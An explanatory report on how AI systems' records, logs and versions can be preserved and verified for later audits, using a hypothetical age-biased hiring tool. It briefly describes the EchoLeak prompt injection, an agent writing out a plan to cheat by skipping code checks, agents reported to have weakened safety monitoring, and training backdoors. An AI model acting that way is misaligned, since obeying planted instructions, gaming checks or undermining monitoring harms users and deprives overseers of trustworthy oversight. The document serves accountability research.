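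A system card therefore can't replace a dated series of changes. A card written for the launch in March 2028 describes the first of the 21 versions. The company could revise the card later, but the tool can change many times between revisions, and a changelog for the card would list edits to the document rather than changes to the software. With a dated series, researchers can start from the launch version and apply each change in order up to the day they want to study. One missing entry can make every later reconstruction wrong, so the company should also save a complete description regularly, perhaps every quarter, to limit how far an error carries forward.

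The Australian Government's technical standard for AI used by public agencies suggests that an entry in such a series include the system version, the modification, who made it, under what authority, and why. The reason is easy to leave out, but it can show whether a result was deliberate or a side effect. If the hiring company recorded that it rewrote its instructions in 2029 "to favour recent qualifications", the researchers would have a good idea where to look.

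A record of changes gives an investigator possible causes of a problem, but it may not show which one was responsible. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI had complete records of its own work and still wasn't certain what had gone wrong. Its best guess was that several changes to training had each looked beneficial but had together made the model flatter users. To test a guess like that, someone has to run the old versions and compare them.

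### What AI agents add

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools, such as a web browser or an email account. *Visibility into AI Agents* argued in 2024 that investigators would need detailed activity logs to trace harms back to an agent's actions. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a log includes inputs, outputs, tool calls, whatever the tools returned, and the model's written-out reasoning.

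With a chatbot, the conversation contains most of what happened, but an agent may take dozens of steps between the request and the result, and the user may see none of them. Suppose the hiring tool had been an agent that looked up each applicant online, compared what it found with the application, and sent the rejection letters. One applicant might have been rejected because the agent found a web page about someone else with the same name. The page may have disappeared by 2034, so the log would need to contain the text the agent read, not just a link.

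Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and the connecting code. Otherwise, an investigator can't tell whether the model ignored a warning or a filter removed it before the model saw it. They also want developers to record each tool's version, the instructions the agent received for using it, how the agent gained access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after use. Some of this never appears in an ordinary activity log. For example, if an agent works through a browser and the log consists of screenshots, the log may not show that somebody agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

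Public accounts of EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, leave out much of what an investigator would need. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The public notices show that the filters failed to stop the instructions and that Copilot followed them. They don't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a request from its user or recognised that they came from elsewhere and followed them anyway, and the two failures might need different repairs. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and reasoning, and the change log for its defences before and after the fix. Public databases of AI incidents don't hold such material, because they draw on news reports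 and voluntary submissions.

A record of what an agent did is stronger evidence than its written account of why. Such an account can look like a confession, as when an OpenAI agent in one test wrote out its plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the answer, and that penalising a model for writing about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

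Agents also hand work to each other. An agent may create several helpers that each exist for a few seconds. If they all act under the user's account, the log will attribute every action to the user. Each helper therefore needs its own identifier and a record of which agent created it, on whose behalf it acted, and what it had permission to do.

An agent's actions are harder to reconstruct when it acts on another organisation's systems. A hiring agent might ask a background-check company for a report, and that company's own agent might query a court database. Each organisation would log only its part, and the logs can be joined only if they share an identifier for the task. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent provides part of this link by signing its web requests, so that a website can verify that a request came from the agent, but the website still can't see which instruction led to it. The organisation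 that coordinates the agents is usually best placed to keep the logs together.

### A standard for logs

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been drafting a standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. The text they put to a vote in November 2025, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should contain, and how to store it and give others access. Triggers can come from ordinary operation (such as a software error or a user's request), automated monitoring (such as detection of unwanted bias or a shift in the model's behaviour), or human oversight (such as an operator stepping in).

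The draft requires organisations to choose which events to log according to risk, rather than giving one list for every system. This keeps the volume of logs manageable but makes later investigation harder. A company that never identified age discrimination as a risk could follow the standard faithfully and log nothing that would reveal it. Even a bias detector would miss it unless someone had set it to check for age. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

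Another requirement partly makes up for this. The technical documentation must explain and justify how the organisation decided which events were relevant and which to log. It must also state what happens when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. From this, the researchers in 2034 could at least learn whether the company had decided against logging applicants' ages or had never considered it.

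Other provisions are looser. Log entries "should" carry a time, which in standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement ("shall"). The system has to let a reader trace connections between events only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible, and a company could dispute each of those conditions.

According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, the standard had just reached the final-draft stage on 5 June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, refers to it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that DIN expects publication in 2026. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at an earlier stage in June. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, and the European one connects it to the logging duty in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. Once the EU formally recognises a European standard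 of this kind, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding part of the law. Until then, following the drafts brings no such presumption.

### Descriptions and working copies

The records described so far document a system, but a developer can also keep the means to run it again, which lets later investigators ask questions that nobody thought of at the time. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) makes a related distinction between controls, such as documentation and quality procedures, and tests of how a system behaves. Controls establish who is accountable and let an auditor trace what happened, while tests supply direct evidence of behaviour, and the paper treats the two as complementary.

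To run an old system again, an investigator needs several things:

- the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour
- the rest of the version identity, including the instructions, filters, settings and connecting code
- the software environment, meaning the operating system and code libraries in the right versions, and sometimes the right kind of hardware
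- saved copies of any outside information the system relied on, such as search results
- the original test questions, with the method of scoring them.

Before relying on a restored系统, researchers can check it by rerunning the old tests. Suppose the hiring company reported in 2028 that its tool agreed with human recruiters on 90 per cent of a set of test applications. If the restored tool also agrees with them on 90 per cent of that set, the restoration has probably worked, and the researchers can test the tool for age bias. If it agrees on only 70 per cent, either the restored tool differs from the original or the 2028 figure was wrong. If the model's answers vary randomly, the researchers should run each application several times and compare the averages.

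A written record, such as a signed approval from 2028, will still be readable in 2034, but a working copy of the system may not run on newer machines. To run it, someone has to keep the old machines, emulate them in software, or update the copy and risk changing how it behaves. A working copy also can't reproduce the conditions in which the system was used. It can show how the tool scores an application, but not whether recruiters in 2029 paid attention to the score.

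The weights are usually the hardest part for an outsider to get. The hiring company may never have had its base model's weights, because companies often use a model that runs on the supplier's computers. If the supplier retires the model and deletes the weights, nobody can restore the tool. If the model's developer publishes the weights, however, anyone can save a copy.

Anthropic announced on 4 November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its retired models, according to Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*. The promise covers every model that Anthropic has released publicly and, from then on, every model in significant internal use, "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Anthropic also promised to write a report on each model at retirement, including interviews with the model. Soon afterwards, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*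 that these steps went beyond anything seen at other AI labs, but that outsiders still needed some form of access to old models.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the downsides of retiring models, along with the loss to users who value a particular model and possible risks to safety and model welfare. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after retirement. The Decoder reported that this was an exception, with no similar commitment for later models, because the cost of running models grows roughly in line with the number on offer.

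The promise to keep model weights is valuable to an auditor because nobody can recreate deleted weights exactly. But it doesn't cover the instructions, filters and test sets that went with them, which an auditor would also need. It also doesn't give outsiders a right to use the stored models, and it lasts only as long as the company. A regulator that wanted more could ask developers to store a complete working copy of each major version and start it up once a year to check that it still runs.

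### The smallest useful set for the hiring tool

Six records would let the researchers answer their question, and three different kinds of organisation hold them.

| Record | Who probably holds it | What the researchers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each application as the tool received it, with the date, the employer and the score | The hiring-tool company | Direct evidence of how the tool treated real people |
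| Each applicant's age | Employers, if anyone | A reliable comparison by age; they could only guess from details such as graduation dates |
| The dated series of versions | The hiring-tool company, with changes to the base model coming from its supplier | The ability to link unfair scores to a particular change |
| Each employer's cut-off score and final decision | Employers | Evidence that a low score cost anyone a job |
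| A working copy of the tool with its original tests | The hiring-tool company and the supplier of the base model | The ability to change an applicant's age and nothing else |
| Test results from before the launch, approvals, waivers and complaints | The hiring-tool company | Evidence of what the company knew, and who made the decision |

The series of versions matters because an average across versions can mislead. Suppose the tool recommended 40 per cent of younger applicants throughout the two years. It also recommended 40 per cent of applicants over fifty for the first 18 months, but that figure fell to 20 per cent after the company changed its instructions in September 2029. If applications arrived at a steady rate, the average for older applicants over the whole period is (18 × 40 + 6 × 20) ÷ 24, or 35 per cent. The gap of five percentage points between the groups might look minor,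 but when the researchers split the scores by version, they find no gap before the change and one of 20 points after it.

That still doesn't prove unfairness, because the older people who applied in late 2029 may have had different qualifications. The researchers could use the logs to compare applicants with similar experience, but the company could reply that the logs missed some relevant difference. The researchers can run a stronger test on the working copy. They take 1,000 real applications, change only the birth dates and the dates of study and employment to make the applicants older, and run the original and altered applications through the version from September 2029. If the older versions of the same people score lower, the tool was responding to age or to dates that reveal it.

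The list leaves out the base model's training data and detailed training logs. These might explain why the tool marked older people down, but the researchers don't need them to establish that it did. The companies must also cooperate with each other. If the supplier retired the base model in 2031 and kept the weights in storage, the researchers couldn't use the hiring company's saved instructions and filters until the supplier agreed to run the model again.

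## How can an outsider tell that records are complete and unaltered?

In 2034 the hiring company gives the researchers what it says is the tool's complete log. The company wrote the log, has stored it for years, and has an interest in how it looks. The researchers therefore need to know:

- whether each entry was true when someone made it
- whether anyone changed it later
- whether anything is missing
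- whether the regulator, the courts and other researchers received the same log.

Cryptography is very good at revealing later changes to records. With help from outsiders, it can also expose a company that gives different logs to different readers. It is much less useful for showing that entries are true or that none are missing.

### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the file gives a very different one. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added it begins with ef537f25. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A regulator who noted a file's hash in 2028 can therefore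 hash the file again in 2034, and if the two hashes match, the file hasn't changed.

A hash chain extends this to a whole log by including the previous hash in each new one. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to", then:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ entry 3)

Editing entry 1 changes h₁, which changes h₂ and h₃. The audit-trail program by Ojewale and colleagues links its entries in this way.

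A company that controls the whole chain can still edit an entry and recalculate every later hash, and the new chain will look valid. It can also delete the most recent entries. An outsider can detect either change only by comparing the log with an earlier hash held outside the company. If the regulator received h₃ in 2028, the company can't later produce a different set of three entries that matches it.

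Chains are also awkward to check. To confirm that one entry belongs to the log, a researcher has to read all the later entries and recalculate every hash from that entry to the latest one. In the hiring tool's log, those entries could be millions of job applications from other people.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Take four entries from the hiring company's log: the fairness tests of 3 March 2028, the waiver of 5 March, the launch on 6 March, and a change to the instructions on 20 March. The company hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. It then hashes a and b together to get g, and c and d together to get h. Hashing g and h together gives the root, a single hash for the whole log.

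```
              root
            /      \
          g          h
        /   \      /   \
       a     b    c     d
       |     |    |     |
    tests waiver launch change
```

An inclusion proof establishes that a particular entry is in the log. Imagine that the regulator has saved the root and that a former employee gives the researchers a copy of the waiver. To prove that this waiver is in the log, the company supplies just two hashes, a and h. The researchers then do three calculations:

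1. They hash the waiver to get b.
2. They hash a and b together to get g.
3. They hash g and h together and compare the result with the regulator's root.

If the two match, the log contained exactly this waiver, word for word. The researchers didn't need to see any of the other entries.

A consistency proof shows that the company has only added to the log. On 6 March the log had three entries, so the company paired g directly with c, and the root was H(g ‖ c). To prove that the four-entry log extends this one, the company supplies c, d and g. The researchers calculate H(g ‖ c) and check it against the old root. Then they hash c and d together to get h, calculate H(g ‖ h), and check that against the new root. Both calculations use the same g and c, so the first three entries can't have changed. If the company had reworded the waiver in between, b and g would be different, and no set of hashes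 would fit both roots.

These proofs stay short because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. An inclusion proof in a log of four entries takes two hashes. In a log of 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) entries, it takes 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. A consistency proof for a log of that size takes at most 31 hashes.

### Certificate Transparency

The web already uses Merkle trees to watch over certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. If one of them issues a certificate for a bank's address to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank, and the bank may not find out. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that lets the bank see every certificate issued in its name. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe how it works:

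1. The authority submits a new certificate to a log. The log's operator returns a signed, dated receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time.
2. The operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and signs the new root, together with the time and the number of entries.
3. The website presents the receipt along with its certificate. Browsers can refuse a certificate that lacks one.
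4. Anyone can read the log. The bank looks for certificates that it never requested, while others ask for inclusion and consistency proofs to check that the operator is keeping its promises.

Someone has to check the logs to find a bad certificate, because the logs don't stop an authority from issuing one and don't detect it themselves. A bad certificate can also be in use for up to twice the promised time before it becomes available for checking.

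Laurie and colleagues note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. The receipts are the part most worth copying for AI, because they help make a log complete. An authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs if browsers will then reject it. Similarly, employers could set their software to reject any score from the hiring tool without a receipt, and the log would then contain every score an employer used. This wouldn't work for the company's own fairness tests, because no outsider is waiting for the results and nobody would notice a missing receipt.

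A dishonest operator could also keep two trees and show one to the regulator and the other to researchers. Each tree would pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Users can detect the deception by comparing the signed roots they have received, a practice known as "gossip", which the specification leaves to future work. If two users hold different roots for the same number of entries, they can prove misconduct because the operator signed both.

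For AI records, a few outside witnesses could do this job. A witness is an organisation that receives each new root, checks that it is consistent with the last one, and keeps it. The hiring company could send a root every day to a regulator, a university and a trade union. Two years of daily roots would take up about 23 kilobytes and reveal nothing about the applicants. At least one witness would have to keep its copies until 2034. The company could still alter an entry before sending that day's root, so important approvals might need a root of their own.

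### Commitments

A developer that needs to keep a document private now but prove later what it said can use a cryptographic commitment. The developer joins the document to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. Later, the developer reveals the document and the number, and anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the hash matches. Without the random number, outsiders could guess at the contents. If the document contained only the word "approved" or "rejected", for example, a competitor could hash both words and see which one matched.

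If the hiring company had published a commitment to its scoring instructions in March 2028, competitors would have learned nothing about the instructions, but the company couldn't substitute a milder version if a court ordered it to disclose them in 2034. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes a similar arrangement for secret surveillance orders. Judges, law enforcement and technology companies would publish commitments to their actions, so the public could hold them to account without the people under investigation being alerted.

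The company might refuse to open a commitment, or say that it has lost the random number. It might also have committed to nonsense in the first place. An outsider would know that something was wrong but not what, though a court could assume the worst. The company might also commit to ten different sets of instructions and later open the most flattering one. To prevent that, the company should label each commitment with the version of the tool it belongs to, and outsiders should be able to see how many commitments exist.

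A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting someone prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. The hiring company could commit to its model, then prove that this model gave a particular applicant 41 points. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes recent systems that can cover an entire generated text with one proof, whereas earlier systems needed a new proof for every step of the model's answer.

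### Checking how a model was trained

Auditors also want to verify what data a developer used for training. They can't reliably find this out from the finished model, so the evidence has to come from the training run itself. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), statistical tests can neither confirm nor rule out with confidence that a particular record was in the training data.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the developer give the auditor a training transcript. This contains the data, the code, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The auditor could test the transcript by repeating the whole run, but a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. Small variations in the hardware would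 also produce a slightly different model each time. Choi and colleagues suggest three cheaper checks:

- The developer derives the run's random seed from a hash of the dataset. The seed determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later claims to have used different data, the order will be completely different and the checkpoints won't fit it.
- The auditor tests what each checkpoint remembers. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and the advantage fades over time. The checkpoint saved after the seventh batch of data should therefore show the biggest improvement on that batch.
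- The auditor repeats short stretches of training that look suspicious and compares the results with the checkpoints.

The main tests of these checks used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, with a checkpoint saved after every 1,000 of its 18,000 training steps. The checks exposed transcripts that joined two runs together, transcripts with invented checkpoints, and claims to have trained on data that the model had never seen. The seed and memory checks used 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training, not counting any stretches of training that were repeated.

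The method can miss a modest amount of undeclared data added in a few places. This gap is serious because such data could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. The auditor also needs access to the developer's confidential data and weights, and the method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't known in advance.

Later researchers have tried to close these gaps. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every training step in a signed chain. Each entry contains a hash of the data and fingerprints of the model before and after the step. The system then replays a random 1 per cent of the steps to check that they happened as recorded. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, training with this system took at most 1.19 times as long in the main multi-processor set-ups. The system also reliably detected added data, which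 the memory check had missed.

Random replay is much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than a single false step. If the system replays each step with a probability of 1 per cent, the chance that *k* false steps all escape replay is 0.99ᵏ. That is 99 per cent for one false step, 37 per cent for 100 and 0.7 per cent for 500. The fast version of the system also relies on signing software that runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or modify this software.

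The order of events matters too. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training that one party carries out for another, the trainer commits to the record of the run before a random draw determines which parts a committee will replay. A trainer who knew the selection in advance could do those parts honestly and cheat on the rest.

Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs to keep the model and data secret from the auditor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes many steps, each depending on the last, and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by proving facts about the finished model instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how the model performed on them. For a model with 13 billion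 parameters, the measured parts of the calculation took 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to verify. A proof like this could show how the hiring tool's model handled a set of test applications, but not what the company had trained it on.

All these methods depend on records that the developer produces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips used for training could occasionally save and sign a snapshot of their memory. An auditor could then compare the developer's transcript with evidence that the developer didn't select. The paper rates the method's feasibility as medium and estimates that it is one to five years away.

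### False entries and missing ones

If a manager at the hiring company enters "age test passed" without running the test, the Merkle tree will preserve the false entry, and an inclusion proof will show only that the entry was in the log. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a hash-chained record of training, states that the chain doesn't prove that any training step was correct. Preserving a false statement is still useful, because the company can't change its story unnoticed when contrary evidence appears.

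Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. Numbering a log's entries exposes deletions, because they leave gaps in the sequence, but it doesn't expose tests that nobody logged. An engineer could run a test with embarrassing results on a separate machine and never mention it.

Auditors can look for omissions by comparing the log with records that other people kept for their own reasons. If employers' files contain 1,000,000 scores from the tool and the company's log has 940,000, 60,000 are missing. A cloud provider's bills may show a weekend of heavy computing that matches no test in the log. The logging software can also write an entry every minute, even when nothing is happening, so that switching it off leaves a gap. These checks would not reveal an objection that someone raised in a meeting but nobody wrote down.

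In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, so a separate service should write an AI system's log, using passwords and permissions that the system doesn't have. The developer's staff could still interfere with that service. This is one reason why Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, a scale for how far an audit can be trusted, go up to audits designed to withstand deception.

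### How medicine handles selective reporting

Medical research has long had a similar problem with omissions. A trial may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, pain and days in hospital. If a drug does nothing, each outcome might still have a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck. With 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. An article that reported only that outcome could mislead readers even if every sentence in it were accurate.

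Clinical trial registers are meant to prevent researchers from changing a trial's planned outcomes unnoticed. Before a trial begins, the researchers enter these outcomes in a public database that records the date. Readers can then compare the plan with the published article. The law requires registration in the United States and many other places.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five leading medical journals made sure that articles matched those plans. They examined all 67 trials that the journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a guideline that requires articles to report every planned outcome and declare any changes. The team compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if there wasn't one, its register entry. When they found a discrepancy, they sent the journal a correction letter.

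| Journal | Trials checked | Trials needing a correction letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes, which are the main ones a trial sets out to measure, and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial, without labelling them as new. The journals that published letters took a median of 99 days to publish them.

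Goldacre and colleagues counted every discrepancy that an article didn't disclose, large or small, and didn't judge whether any of them would harm patients. The figures therefore don't show that 58 trials reached the wrong conclusion. The team put all its working online, where readers found two mistakes among 756 reported discrepancies.

Registration made it possible to find the discrepancies, though checking each trial took between one and seven hours. It didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes, and most of the journals' promises to enforce the rules turned out to be weak, with two of the five journals rejecting every letter.

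### What registering AI evaluations would require

AI developers can be similarly selective by testing a model with many prompts and settings, then publishing the results that look best. *Reproducibility* (2025) noted that the journals and conferences where AI researchers publish did not require them to register experiments in advance.

Several proposals deal with registering evaluation plans before testing begins. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register the kinds of harm they will test for, the lowest failure rate they intend to detect, how they will choose test cases, and which results would affect their decision to release the model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds the exact model and prompts to that list and recommends that reviewers find out how many configurations the researchers tried. *STREAM (ChemBio)*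 (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. *Evaluation Cards* cites another protocol, PREP-Eval, for registering and reporting AI evaluations in general.

For the hiring tool's age test, a useful registration might contain:

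- a hash of the full version identity, so that the company can't test one version and release another
- the test applications, or a commitment to them
- the number of runs, and how the company will combine the results
- the gap between age groups that would count as a failure
- what the company will do if the tool fails
- a date by which it will report the result, even if it abandons the test.

Registering the number of test cases in advance helps readers judge a test that finds no harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every 1,000 prompts, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen prompts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With 200 prompts, the chance is 18 per cent. If a developer registers a test with 200 prompts, readers can therefore tell beforehand that finding no harmful answers will prove very little.

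Public registration could spoil some tests, because developers might train their models on the questions. Questions about biological weapons could also be dangerous in themselves. In those cases the developer could publish a commitment and leave a sealed copy with a regulator.

A bigger difficulty is that AI tests are quick. A drug trial needs patients, hospitals and often years of work, so researchers would struggle to run one secretly before registering it. The hiring company could run its age test in an afternoon, see that the tool passed, and register the test the next morning. The registration date would be genuine, but it wouldn't show that the company had planned the test before seeing the result. An independent body could prevent this by withholding the test questions until the developer had registered its plan, or by running the test itself. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and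 Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies maintain hidden test sets, mainly because models do misleadingly well on public ones.

Plans also change for good reasons, as when a developer fixes a fault halfway through testing and must evaluate a new version. A register should allow dated amendments, with reasons, and keep the original plan visible. Someone would then have to compare each system card with the plans behind it and have the authority to demand a correction. COMPare's researchers needed up to seven hours to check a trial with around 14 planned outcomes, and a 319-page system card would take far longer.

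## How long does the law require records to be kept?

Researchers in 2034 can't use a hash that a regulator saved in 2028 if the company has deleted the matching log. Under the EU's AI Act, the hiring company would have to keep its technical documentation until March 2038, ten years after the launch, but after six months it might be free to delete the logs of what the tool did.

### High-risk systems in the EU

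The AI Act's strictest record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems such as the hiring tool. Annex III lists many of these systems by use. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider, and an organisation that uses it a deployer. Here the company that supplies the hiring tool is the provider, and the employers that use it are deployers.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because of delays in writing the technical standards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, they start on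 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

Whether these rules apply can therefore depend on a system's launch date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that an Annex III system already on the market before 2 December 2027 is covered only if it is substantially modified after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a modification. The hiring tool launched in March 2028, so the rules cover it. If the company had launched it in November 2027, the rules would have applied only if at least one of the tool's 20 later changes was substantial. If none was, the company could have withdrawn the tool in March 2030 without ever having to keep these records.

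#### Technical documentation

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the amended Act. Under Article 11, a provider must draw up technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, including a description of the system, test reports signed and dated by the people responsible, and a description of relevant changes over the system's life. Smaller companies, now including many with up to 749 employees, may supply this information in a simplified form.

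Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The same period applies to the declaration that the system complies with the Act, to documents about the provider's quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and changing its products), and to any papers from an outside certification body. Providers of hiring tools normally assess their own compliance, so they may not have any certification papers.

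Other organisations sometimes hold copies. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documentation for the same ten years. An importer keeps the instructions for use and the declaration of compliance. Comparing copies could reveal that a provider had rewritten its own. If the provider goes bankrupt, each member state sets the conditions under which the documents stay available, so the protection may vary by country.

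Article 18 has two weaknesses for anyone studying a system over time. First, the ten years start at launch, so documents about a change in February 2030 must be kept for only eight years. If a product stayed in use for twelve years, the duty to keep its launch documents could end while people were still using it, although a substantial modification might start a new period. Second, neither Article 11 nor Article 18 expressly requires the provider to keep old versions of its documentation. The hiring company could replace its description of the 2028 instructions with a description of the 2029 ones and still have up-to-date documentation. The description of changes should preserve some trace of the original, but perhaps not its wording.

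#### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring of the system after launch, and to deployers' monitoring of its operation.

The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring tools, so the company would have to decide which events are relevant. It might conclude that it needs to log errors and unusual patterns but not every applicant's score.

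Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The Act doesn't state when the six months begin, but the natural reading is that they run separately for each entry, from the day the system recorded it.

Six months is the minimum retention period, and a regulator could argue for a longer one. Hiring logs, for example, might reasonably need to be kept at least as long as a rejected applicant has to bring a discrimination claim. A company could reply that data-protection law discourages it from storing people's applications longer than necessary. There is no decision on this yet because the duty hasn't started.

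The phrase "under their control" creates another gap. If the company that makes the hiring tool runs it on its own servers, employers may control no logs. The supplier of the base model may have its own log of every request, but Article 19 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and selling a general-purpose model to the toolmaker doesn't make the supplier one. Many financial institutions must keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Logs of a loan rejection by a bank's software may therefore be kept longer than logs of a job rejection by the hiring tool.

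### General-purpose models

Separate rules apply to the base model. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them, and to give information to companies that build on them. It has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The article doesn't set a retention period, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. The European Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply.

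Under the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025, reproduced by AGORA), developers update a model's documentation when the model changes and keep the previous versions until ten years after the model went on the market. This is better for later researchers than Article 18 because it explicitly protects old versions. But the period again starts at launch. Suppose the supplier of the hiring tool's base model released it in June 2027 and updated it in June 2029. If the update counted as the same model, the supplier could discard the documentation for both versions in June 2037, only eight years after the update.

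The chapter also commits developers to protecting these records from "unintended alterations". That phrase clearly covers accidents, but it less clearly covers a developer deliberately altering its own records.

A second chapter, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues treat three groups of records differently:

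- Developers keep descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety measures and its integration into other systems for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.
- They keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.
- They keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but the chapter doesn't state for how long. They also don't have to store this information in one place, provided they can compile it when the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, asks for it.

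Summaries of the Code can obscure these differences. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a ten-year minimum for "detailed records of safety and risk management activities", which seems to include the decisions. In the chapter itself, the ten-year sentence comes before the paragraph on decisions and refers to the descriptions in the first group. A developer that relied on the chapter's wording could therefore keep a full account of a model's tests for ten years but lose the record of why it judged the results acceptable.

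The five-year retention period for an incident write-up starts when the developer writes it, even if the incident happened years earlier. A developer that wrote up a 2027 incident in 2029 would have to keep the write-up until 2034. But it can only keep the information it still has when it learns of the incident. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by then, and conclude that developers need to start tracking it before an incident occurs. Their chapter does not specify how long developers should keep ordinary usage logs for that purpose.

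### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also publish a transparency report with each new model, including summaries of their risk assessments.

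*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) lets a developer remove sensitive passages from the documents it publishes under the law, for example to protect trade secrets, but requires it to keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule doesn't state when the five years start. More importantly, it doesn't require the developer to keep the tests that its published summaries are based on. If a developer ran ten tests and summarised only six, omitting the other four wouldn't obviously count as a redaction, so the developer might not have to keep their results.

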